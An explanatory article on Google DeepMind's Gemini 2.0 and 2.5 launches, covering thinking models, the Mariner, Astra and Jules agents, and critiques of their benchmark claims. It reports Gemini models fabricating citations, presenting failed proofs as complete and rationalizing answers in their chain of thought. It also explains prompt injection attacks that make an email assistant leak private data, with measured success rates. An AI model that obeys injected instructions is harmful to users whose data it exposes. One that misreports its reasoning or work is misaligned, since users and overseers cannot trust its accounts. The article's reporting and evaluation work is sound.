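# Koray Kavukcuoglu's announcements of Gemini 2.0 and the Gemini 2.5 "thinking" models

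## Who Kavukcuoglu is, what he announced, and what a "thinking" model is

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a computer scientist who runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's AI models. Between December 2024 and March 2025, when he was its chief technology officer, he signed three announcements about Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name. In December he and Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, presented Gemini 2.0 as a model for agents, which are AI systems that take actions (clicking, searching, editing code) over several steps towards a goal. In March he introduced Gemini 2.5 as a "thinking" model, Google's name for a model trained to produce intermediate reasoning before answering. He also wrote that Google would build this ability into all of its models from then on. Critics objected when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before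 publishing a model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and safety tests.

All three announcements are company texts. They show what Kavukcuoglu asserted in his job, and they are weak evidence of what he privately believes.

### From research to running the laboratory

Kavukcuoglu is a former aerospace engineer who moved into computer science at New York University. He did his doctorate there under Yann LeCun, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. After working at NEC Laboratories America, Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, when it was an independent British start-up. Google bought it two years later.

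He founded the deep learning team at DeepMind. Google's company biography of him, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, singles out the team's best-known results, DQN and WaveNet. DQN (short for Deep Q-Network) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and WaveNet generated realistic speech as a raw audio signal. DQN learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score as the only guide. Google now uses methods from the same family to train its thinking models. The Royal Academy of Engineering's page on him as a fellow, *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, credits him with more than 100,000 citations.

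When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in April 2023, Hassabis (2023) told staff that Kavukcuoglu would lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. In June 2025, three months after the Gemini 2.5 announcement, he also became Google's chief AI architect. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, described this as a new senior vice president role in which he would coordinate AI-powered products and report directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet.

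The largest change came on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis announced, in staff messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. This gives him the authority to carry out what he wrote in March 2025, that all of Google's models would think. He does not have Hassabis's old title. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he reports to Pichai and that the laboratory no longer has a stand-alone chief executive. Hassabis added that Kavukcuoglu and his fellow leads had already been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". Kavukcuoglu still signs launch posts, including *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on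 18 November.

### The three posts

- 11 December 2024: Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, and showed several agent prototypes. They signed "on behalf of the Gemini team".
- 5 February 2025: Kavukcuoglu announced that 2.0 Flash was generally available, so that developers could build finished products on it. Google's February post also introduced an experimental 2.0 Pro and a cheaper model, 2.0 Flash-Lite.
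- 25 March 2025: Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. He signed alone, as chief technology officer. Google updated the post a day later with new test results.

The February post is attributed to Kavukcuoglu because Megan Crouse of eWeek quoted from it under his name. Its date comes from *Gemini 2.0*, a companion piece for developers (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025).

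The December page contains a note signed by Pichai, followed by an announcement under the separate byline of Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu. Google's New Zealand blog ran *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024) under Hassabis's byline and did not open with Pichai's note. Some of the most quotable lines on the original page are therefore Pichai's alone. He defined "agentic" models as those that can think several steps ahead and act for a user under supervision, and wrote that Gemini 2.0 was about making information "much more useful". The phrase "agentic era" can fairly be attributed to Kavukcuoglu as well, because it appears in the headline over the joint text and his February post opens with it.

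OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Google followed with its first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in the week after the December launch. Albergotti (2024) wrote in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model* that it used techniques that o1 had pioneered. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

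### What happens before the answer

In his March post, Kavukcuoglu described thinking models as "capable of reasoning through their thoughts before responding". He defined reasoning as the ability to analyze information, draw logical conclusions, take context into account and make informed decisions. This definition lists abilities without explaining the mechanism. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), a technical document that Google published later, uses "Thinking" in a more technical sense, to mean computation that the model performs at the time of use.

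A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get the next token, the computer runs the text so far through the neural network once, from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The computer then adds the new token to the text and runs the next pass on the result.

Earlier Gemini models began their answer immediately after the user's question. The first forward pass therefore had to produce the first token of the answer, whether the question was about the capital of France or a competition algebra problem. A harder question did not get more computation before the reply began.

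Before it answers, a thinking model generates tokens that are not part of the answer, called its chain of thought. Each token requires another forward pass, and every later pass can use the tokens already generated, so the text works like scratch paper. According to the Gemini Team, this stage can run to tens of thousands of forward passes. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 English words.

Google's developer guide to thinking gives, as an example of a hard task, the first problem of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The task is to find the sum of all whole-number bases *b* greater than 9 for which 17 in base *b* divides 97 in base *b*.

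The answer is 70. A model that has to reply with a bare number at once must get there from the wording of the question in a pass or two, and unless its training data happened to contain the solution, it is close to guessing. A chain of thought can take the problem in pieces. This one is an illustration and not a transcript:

1. In base *b*, "17" means *b* + 7 and "97" means 9*b* + 7.
2. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the number *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 exactly when it divides 56.
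3. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 is greater than 16. The only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56.
4. So *b* is 21 or 49. To check: 196 is 7 × 28, and 448 is 8 × 56.
5. The sum is 21 + 49 = 70.

None of these lines is difficult once the line before it is on the page. That is the whole trick, or most of it.

An ordinary model can also write out such steps in its visible answer if the user asks it to. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, and Kavukcuoglu mentioned it as one of the techniques Google had explored for a long time. The developer of a thinking model has trained it to reason this way, and to do it well, even when the user doesn't ask.

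The training happens in post-training, which follows the model's first large pass over data and shapes how it answers and acts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the AIME problem, the score could depend only on whether the final number is 70, so nobody has to write out a model solution. If checking step 4 tends to lead to right answers, checking becomes more common.

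The Gemini Team lists two sources for such scores. "Verifiable rewards" suit tasks such as problems with a checkable answer, while rewards generated by another model can cover tasks that have no simple check. The team also devoted a larger share of computing power to reinforcement learning and changed the algorithms to keep longer training runs stable. Some of the training tasks required several actions in a row and the use of tools such as search. This connects thinking models to agents, which also have to work out what to do next from what has just happened.

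The team's three-paragraph section on thinking describes a type of method but gives no reward formula and no figure for the computing power used in training. An outside laboratory could not rebuild Gemini's thinking from it.

### How long to think, and who sets the limit

More reasoning takes more time and costs more money, so Google trained the model to match the length of its reasoning to the apparent difficulty of the question. *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (Doshi, 2025) gives three examples. Translating "thank you" into Spanish should take little reasoning, finding the probability that two dice add up to 7 should take a medium amount, and calculating the maximum bending stress in a loaded steel beam should take a lot.

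Developers can also set a limit of their own, the thinking budget, which is a number of tokens. Doshi described it as a cap: the model may stop well short of it if the question is easy. The settings differ from model to model, as Google's guide shows:

| Model | If the developer sets no budget | Possible budgets, in tokens | Can the developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model adjusts the length itself | 128 to 32,768 | No |
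| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model adjusts the length itself | 0 to 24,576 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No thinking | 512 to 24,576 | Yes |

The same guide warns that a model may exceed its budget on some prompts, so the cap is not strict. With Gemini 3, in November 2025, Google largely replaced exact numbers with thinking levels, such as "low" or "high", that developers choose. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes these levels as relative guidelines that do not guarantee any number of tokens.

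Budgets also allow a fairly clean test of whether thinking helps, because researchers can change the budget alone, whereas an old model and a new one differ in many other ways. The Gemini Team varied the budget and found that accuracy rose significantly as it grew on AIME 2025, on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are Google's own measurements, on subjects where answers are easy to check and where one would expect step-by-step work to help most.

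### From Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5

Google's first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was a side project, separate from the main Gemini line. Silicon Republic's *Google unveils new AI model with 'stronger reasoning capabilities'* (2024) dates its release to 19 December 2024, eight days after the launch of Gemini 2.0. Google labelled it experimental, meaning that the public could use it before the company declared it finished. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, quoted documentation in which Google promised stronger reasoning than the base version of 2.0 Flash.

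According to the technology site Maginative, Flash Thinking accepted at most 32,000 tokens of input and could output only text. Unlike o1, it displayed its full reasoning as it worked. In January Google issued an update with better reasoning and room for longer inputs. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Thinks Faster* described the update as gaining ground on o1 and DeepSeek-R1. With the February post, Flash Thinking reached the Gemini app, but as a separate menu entry, so users who wanted reasoning had to know to select it.

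Gemini 2.5 dropped the separate entry for a thinking model. The Gemini Team presents it as the result of the same line of training, now "a single model" that thinks across all subjects and can work with images, audio, video and more than a million tokens of input. The team still classes the standard 2.0 Flash as a non-thinking model, so the two generations differ in more than branding.

Flash Thinking showed its chain of thought, but developers who use Google's current models see only summaries of it. They still pay for all the thinking tokens, not just the summary, according to Google's guide.

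Some of the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 came from changes other than thinking. Kavukcuoglu attributed the new level of performance to combining "a significantly enhanced base model with improved post-training", and the Gemini Team reports a considerable gain over earlier Gemini models right after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning.

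## The December 2024 launch: Gemini 2.0 as a model for agents

Most people could not use the agent prototypes announced in December 2024. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were fairly open about this, calling the practical use of agents a research area and describing their own work as in "the early stages of development". Their larger claim was that Gemini 2.0 Flash had the abilities that make a new class of agents possible.

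### The abilities behind the claim

Unlike a chatbot, an agent has to act as well as return text, and function calling gives it a way to do so. A developer gives the model a description of each available function, such as one that looks up train times. To use a function, the model outputs a structured request containing the function's name and inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu listed "compositional" function calling, in which the model chains such requests, for example by finding the nearest station and then looking up trains from it.

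Native tool use means that Google trained the model to call tools itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash could call Google Search, run code and use functions that outside developers supplied. The Gemini Team describes Gemini 2.0 as Google's first model family trained to call tools like Search natively, and its comparison of models lists tool use for 2.0 Flash but for neither of the previous-generation 1.5 models.

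Many websites offer no function for an agent to call, so it has to click and type on pages designed for people. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that 2.0 Flash could do this. They also listed planning, following complex instructions, understanding images, handling long inputs and responding faster among its abilities. Speed matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because one task may take dozens of responses. They gave no measurements of how much each ability contributed, so the list is a plausible but untested explanation of why the prototypes worked.

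### Astra, Mariner and Jules

Project Astra was a talking assistant that could also see through a phone's camera. Google had introduced it earlier in 2024, and invited testers were using it on Android phones. The version built on Gemini 2.0 could switch between languages within a conversation and use Google Search, Maps and Lens, Google's image-recognition tool. It could remember up to ten minutes of the current session as well as some earlier conversations. A small group was about to try it on prototype glasses.

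Project Mariner, a new prototype, was a Chrome extension that read the page on the screen, both as an image and as text, code and forms, then clicked, scrolled and typed to carry out the user's request. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu hedged more about Mariner than about the other prototypes. They wrote that it showed browsing by an agent was "becoming technically possible", although it was slow and not always accurate, and predicted that both faults would "improve rapidly over time".

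Jules was a coding agent that worked inside GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It could take a description of a bug or a missing feature, draw up a plan, and carry it out under a developer's supervision.

The post also described agents that watched a video game and advised the player. Google was testing these agents with Supercell, the maker of *Clash of Clans*. Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and compiles a report, did reach paying customers that day, but it appears only in Pichai's note.

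### What the 83.5% measured

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu gave a benchmark score for only one agent, Mariner, which achieved 83.5% on WebVoyager. They described this as a state-of-the-art result. They gave no figures for Astra or Jules.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, introduced both the benchmark and a browser agent of the same name. Their description of the agent is a good guide to how such systems work. At step *t*, the model receives a context

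*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *I*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, each *o* is an observation of the page (a screenshot with some text) and each *a* is an action already taken. The model outputs the next action, such as clicking on box 12 or scrolling down. The browser carries it out and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. He and colleagues allowed 15.

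The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and three of Google's own services. One task asks for the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4. Another asks where someone near a certain zip code could pick up an iPad cover. The benchmark excludes websites that require a login, so it doesn't test much of what people might want an agent to do, such as paying a bill or answering email.

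Grading is difficult because prices change and many questions have several good answers. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable and complete list of correct answers, so the rest require a grader's judgment. Human graders look at every screenshot and action and decide whether the agent succeeded, even if it took a roundabout route. He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as an automatic grader. It agreed with the human graders 85.3% of the time.

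The WebVoyager paper's own agent scored 59.1%, so Mariner's 83.5% appears to be a large advance. If Google ran all 643 tasks, Mariner completed about 537 of them. But Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not say whether Google ran them all, or whether people or a model graded the results.

They also left "single agent setup" undefined. The natural reading is that one agent handled each task alone. The phrase does not establish how many attempts Mariner had at each task or whether only one answer counted. The score measures Mariner as a whole, including the software around the model, which can make a large difference. The agent that He and colleagues built fell from 59.1% to 40.1% when it had to work from a text description of each page without screenshots.

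### A harder test for browser agents

Four months after the launch, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress* that WebVoyager scores made agents look much better than they were. They built a deliberately crude agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. This suggests that about half of the benchmark requires hardly any of the navigation that Mariner was supposed to demonstrate.

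They also found the automatic grading less reliable than He and colleagues had reported. It matched human judgment 73.9% of the time with one OpenAI model as the grader and 78.7% with another. Agents often made up details in their final answers and the grader accepted them, which tended to inflate scores. This objection applies to Mariner's score only if Google used automatic grading.

Xue and colleagues then had people grade six agents on a new set of 300 tasks across 136 websites. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, came first with 61.3%, and a version of Anthropic's Claude scored 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%.

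Mariner was not among the six, so these results don't show how well it would have performed. The reported WebVoyager scores for Operator and an agent called Browser Use were both close to 90%, but on the harder test Browser Use scored 30%, less than half of Operator's result. A high WebVoyager score therefore did not reliably predict a high score on the harder test. However, Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search, which isolates navigation skill but also forbids a shortcut that a sensible user would welcome.

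Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu admitted that Mariner was slow, and so was Operator. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on some of the hardest tasks.

### A much longer task: Pokémon

WebVoyager tasks are short, so they don't show whether a Gemini model could pursue a goal over thousands of actions. The best-documented early evidence on that question comes from the next generation of the model. On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt to play *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s. The Gemini Team describes the experiment in its technical report.

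The model finished the game after 813 hours. Zhang changed the agent setup during this first run as difficulties arose, so the run shows what the model could do with a developer's help. He kept the setup fixed for the second run, which took 406.5 hours and is better evidence of autonomy. He also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for that run, so the shorter time may not be due to the setup alone.

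Both runs relied heavily on the software around the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to read the game's screen from raw pixels, so Zhang's software took information from the game's memory and supplied it as text. When he removed the images for part of the game, the model played about as well as before. The achievement is therefore some evidence of planning ability, but very little evidence of the visual skill that a browser agent needs. Two helper tools, which were separately instructed copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved boulder puzzles and worked out routes through mazes, some as long as 150 actions.

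Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens of input, but once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The Gemini Team calls this observation anecdotal. It is consistent with an earlier choice by He and colleagues, whose browser agent kept only the three latest observations of web pages because too many might confuse the model. A model can be able to find a fact in a very long record but still be bad at using that record to decide what to do next.

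### Mariner's safeguards

An agent that acts in someone's browser can do damage, by mistake or because an outsider has manipulated it. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described three protections for Mariner. Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the browser's active tab. It asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as buying something. Google was also training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any from third parties.

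The last of these was a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and this material as parts of one input, and nothing in that input forces it to treat the first as a command and the second as information.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first wrote that "we're working to ensure" that the model learns the right priority. In the next sentence, they wrote that this "prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts", as though the work were done. They gave no test results for either claim.

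Google did publish a test later, of a different system. The Gemini Team set up a simulated assistant that could summarize a user's emails and send new ones. An attacker's email tried to make it send out private information from an earlier conversation, in this case an invented passport number. The team used three automated attack methods and measured how often the best attack from each one succeeded across 500 scenarios held back for the purpose:

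| Attack method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

These rates show that the model family behind Mariner had not learned to reliably put the user's instructions first. They were not measured on Mariner itself, which had a confirmation step and may have had further protections from Google. They also don't show how often an ordinary scam email would work, because the Gemini Team selected the most effective attacks. Against one method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than its predecessor, 1.5 Flash, by 16.2 percentage points. The Gemini Team attributes this to a more capable model also giving attackers more to exploit.

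For Gemini 2.5 the team added training against such attacks, and every rate in the table fell. For 2.5 Pro, TAP's success rate fell by a large amount, but the rates for the other two attacks fell by only a few points. An attack that works three times in ten is still a serious problem for an assistant with access to someone's inbox. The confirmation step is therefore the more important of Mariner's protections, because it can stop a purchase even after an attacker has fooled the model. But it helps only with the actions that Google classed as sensitive, and only if the user reads what they are approving.

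### Reception, and what became of the prototypes

In launch-day coverage, Hassabis presented agents as a continuation of DeepMind's earlier work. "We were always working towards agent-based systems," he told Axios in *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (2024), describing them as a step towards AI that matches human abilities. Axios also reported that the new model was starting to power the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The entry *Mariner* in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the browser prototype's deployment date as "Not deployed" and mentions a waiting list for testers.

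Mariner later reached subscribers in a rather different form. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, it could work on up to ten tasks at once on virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a company's servers. Users could watch through live views and read a written account of each step. The December 2024 design had kept the agent in the user's active tab. Users can't watch ten tasks as closely as one, so the later version was more convenient but harder to supervise.

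In May 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported that Google was shutting down Mariner and moving many of its features into Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, the service developers use to access the models.

Jules lasted a little longer. Google opened it to the public as a test version in May 2025 and announced on 29 October 2026 that it would wind it down, as Europa Press reported in *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Google is moving its abilities into Antigravity, the platform for coding with agents that it launched alongside Gemini 3. Hale (2026), in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, emphasized that the product had lasted less than two years. Google called Jules an experiment that had shaped several other products, which is consistent with how Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first described it. Users apparently have time to move, since Jules will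 become read-only after 11 November 2027, according to 24 Канал in *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску*.

Google intended from the beginning for Astra to feed into other products, starting with the Gemini app and glasses. In mid-2025 the Gemini Team still listed it, along with Mariner and Jules, among the Google products that used Gemini.

Google's browser agent is still in use without the Mariner name, and prompt injection is still a security problem for it. *Google'dan yapay zeka ajanları için simüle edilmiş internet ortamı* (Webrazzi, November 2026) describes Mirror Dimension, a simulated web on which Google tests Chrome's agents without touching real sites, partly to measure how well they resist prompt injection.

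## The March 2025 post: built-in reasoning and the benchmark claims

In the March post, Kavukcuoglu argued that reasoning is more than "classification and prediction" and that a model that reasons before it answers is more accurate. Google had learned to train such models, so it would train all its models this way to handle harder problems and support more capable agents. Most of his evidence was benchmark scores, nearly all of which came with a condition.

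### How much of the gain came from thinking

Kavukcuoglu did not say how much of the improvement came from the better base model and how much came from the better post-training. Comparing Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 can't separate the two effects, because Google changed the base model and the post-training at once.

The Gemini Team's thinking-budget experiment is the best evidence that thinking itself raises scores, but it doesn't show how well the new base model would have done with the old post-training.

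In the team's other results, the non-thinking Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.7% on AIME 2025, and 2.5 Flash scored 72.0%. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory, the score fell slightly, from 29.9% to 26.9%. One would expect this pattern if thinking accounted for much of the AIME gain, since thinking doesn't help a model recall a fact it never learned. Among the Pro models, however, the SimpleQA score rose from 24.9% for 1.5 Pro to 54.0% for 2.5 Pro, and a better base model is the likelier explanation for that gain. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google also changed the training data between generations.

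### First place on LMArena

On LMArena, then also known as Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Kavukcuoglu wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had entered the leaderboard in first place "by a significant margin". The lead was close to 40 points (Buntz, 2025, *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*), and the model's score was 1,443 (Beebom, *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shattering Records on Humanity's Last Exam*).

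The points work like Elo ratings in chess. If one model is *D* points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes between them, leaving ties aside, is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a lead of 40 points, 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794, so *P* is 1/1.794, or about 56%, which leaves the runner-up about 44 votes in every 100. By the same formula, the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a lead of 122 points, would beat Gemini 1.5 Pro about 67% of the time.

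A 40-point lead was large for the top of this leaderboard, where second and third place were soon only four points apart, but it was much smaller than a user might imagine on reading "significant margin". The lead shrank a little when OpenAI updated GPT-4o the day after the launch. DeepLearning.AI's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* listed Gemini at 1,437 and the new GPT-4o at 1,406. With that 31-point lead, Gemini would be expected to win about 54% of the votes between the two.

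Kavukcuoglu took the leaderboard result to indicate "a highly capable model equipped with high-quality style", but the votes don't separate capability from style. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's outputs are to typical users on typical queries, rather than how well it performs in long tasks where mistakes matter.

A month after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more technical criticism. It found that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 privately tested models from Meta and 10 from Google, and most of Google's were versions of Gemini. According to Beebom, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been on the site under the codename "nebula" before its release.

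Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. A measured score is the model's true strength plus luck in which prompts and voters it got. A company that tests several versions and publishes the highest score is therefore partly selecting for luck, and on average that score will be higher than the score from a single test. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052.

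The size of the effect in practice is disputed. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any company could test models privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

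Willison was disappointed by Arena's first, shorter response, in which Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies had released. He thought this skipped the most interesting point, that a company can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. Arena later promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Google's count of 10 would not have exceeded that limit.

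Private testing probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Subtracting Arena's full 11 points still leaves 29, and Google's closest competitors could test privately too. Access to data is harder to dismiss. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data. They also found that raising such data's share of a small model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues did not show that Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

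### One attempt or many

Kavukcuoglu wrote that 2.5 Pro led on GPQA and AIME 2025 "without test-time techniques that increase cost, like majority voting". In majority voting, a developer pays to run the model on the same question many times, perhaps 64, and submits the most common answer. Correct runs all reach the same answer, while wrong runs tend to give different ones, so the correct answer can still be the most common even if the model is right only 40% of the time.

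The condition is essential to the claim. In March, Gemini scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond and 86.7% on AIME 2025, each with a single attempt. Buntz pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 84.8% on GPQA with multiple attempts, and that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had reached 93.3% on AIME. Their single-attempt scores appear in a table that Google DeepMind published in May:

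| Model | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, multiple attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 84.0% | not given | 86.7% |
| Grok 3 | 80.2% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 84.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | not given | 70.0% |

Comparing single attempts is fair, arguably fairer than the alternative, since most people ask a question once. But the differences can be small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 0.8-point gap between Gemini's single attempt and Claude's best result is fewer than two questions.

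On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by hundreds of experts, Gemini's 18.8% was the best result among models that did not use tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8.9%. A model with a search engine can look up an obscure fact instead of relying on its training, so scores with and without tools measure different things. For example, in June 2025 Google's Deep Research agent, which was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could browse the web, scored 26.9% on the exam, or 32.4% with more computing power, while the model alone scored 21.6%.

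### Right answers and bad proofs

AIME answers are just numbers, so a model gets full marks for a correct number even if its reasoning is wrong. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through AIME, requires complete proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six 2025 USAMO problems, with four attempts at each problem. Two graders per problem, with experience of national olympiad teams or their final selection rounds, marked the proofs out of 7.

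The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. It nearly solved Problem 1, with 6.5 points, got half marks on Problem 4, and scored almost nothing on the other four. But it was one of only four models to score above 5%, and Google's earlier Flash Thinking model scored 1.8 points. The graders marked Gemini after the initial round and its proofs were not fully anonymous, but this could hardly explain the gap between 25% here and 86.7% on AIME.

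The models almost always presented their failed proofs as complete. Unlike the other models, Gemini also cited theorems that don't seem to exist. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that Petrov and colleagues could not find. They suspected that the model had learned to rely on internet access in training and, without it, produced convincing citations.

Reinforcement learning on final answers would encourage some of this, because a model scored only on whether the last number is right isn't penalized for inventing a lemma. Petrov and colleagues saw a sign of such training in how often models boxed a final answer on problems that didn't need one.

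Google quickly made progress on proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. That version used Deep Think, which develops several hypotheses in parallel and evaluates them before answering, so it had much more help than the March model had in a single attempt.

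A model's displayed thoughts may not show how it reached an answer, even when the answer is correct. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of reversed questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. When they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 tries. In the example they print, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 tries, and the printed response argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. The model seems to have leaned towards "no" first and then produced an argument for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this kind of inconsistency on only 7 of 4,834 pairs, or 0.14%, compared with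 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is reassuring, but the test used fairly simple factual questions and catches only rationalizations that lead to contradictory answers. Arcuschin and colleagues, three of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

### Coding

Kavukcuoglu's benchmark claims were weakest on coding. He wrote that 2.5 Pro was "leading on common coding, math and science benchmarks", but the 63.8% he reported on SWE-bench Verified, which he called the industry standard for coding agents, was below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%. Buntz noted that OpenAI's o3-mini also beat 2.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, by 74.1% to 70.4%. DeepLearning.AI found that Gemini beat all its rivals on seven of the 12 benchmarks in Google's comparison.

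SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source software project and checks its solution by running the project's tests. Gemini achieved its score "with a custom agent setup", meaning that Google had written its own software to let the model search the code, edit files and try again. Google did not describe this software in the announcement. As with Mariner in December, the score depends on both the model and its setup, so a developer using the same model with a different tool could get a rather different result.

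Kavukcuoglu also wrote that the model "excels at creating visually compelling web apps". LMArena's separate leaderboard for web development, WebDev Arena, tests almost exactly that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, reported that Gemini was second there, well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ("SoTA" stands for "state of the art".)

### What users and outside testers found

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collected early reactions and called them the most positive he had seen for any model. Several people told him that Gemini was the first model to manage a task they had tried on every new release. One programmer said it had found that his test data was wrong by checking it against a technical standard he hadn't supplied, after o3-mini had treated the tests as correct. Another user gave it 50 pages of rough strategy notes and got back a framework he thought he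 could not have improved.

The complaints were more scattered. People found the model's writing dry and its code overcomplicated. One user caught it claiming that a luxury watchmaker would employ astrophysicists. Another gave it a hard theorem in abstract algebra, and it took the right approach for eight lemmas, then stated a false ninth and made up a proof. This closely matches the behavior that Petrov and colleagues found. Some users still preferred Claude for building simple web apps.

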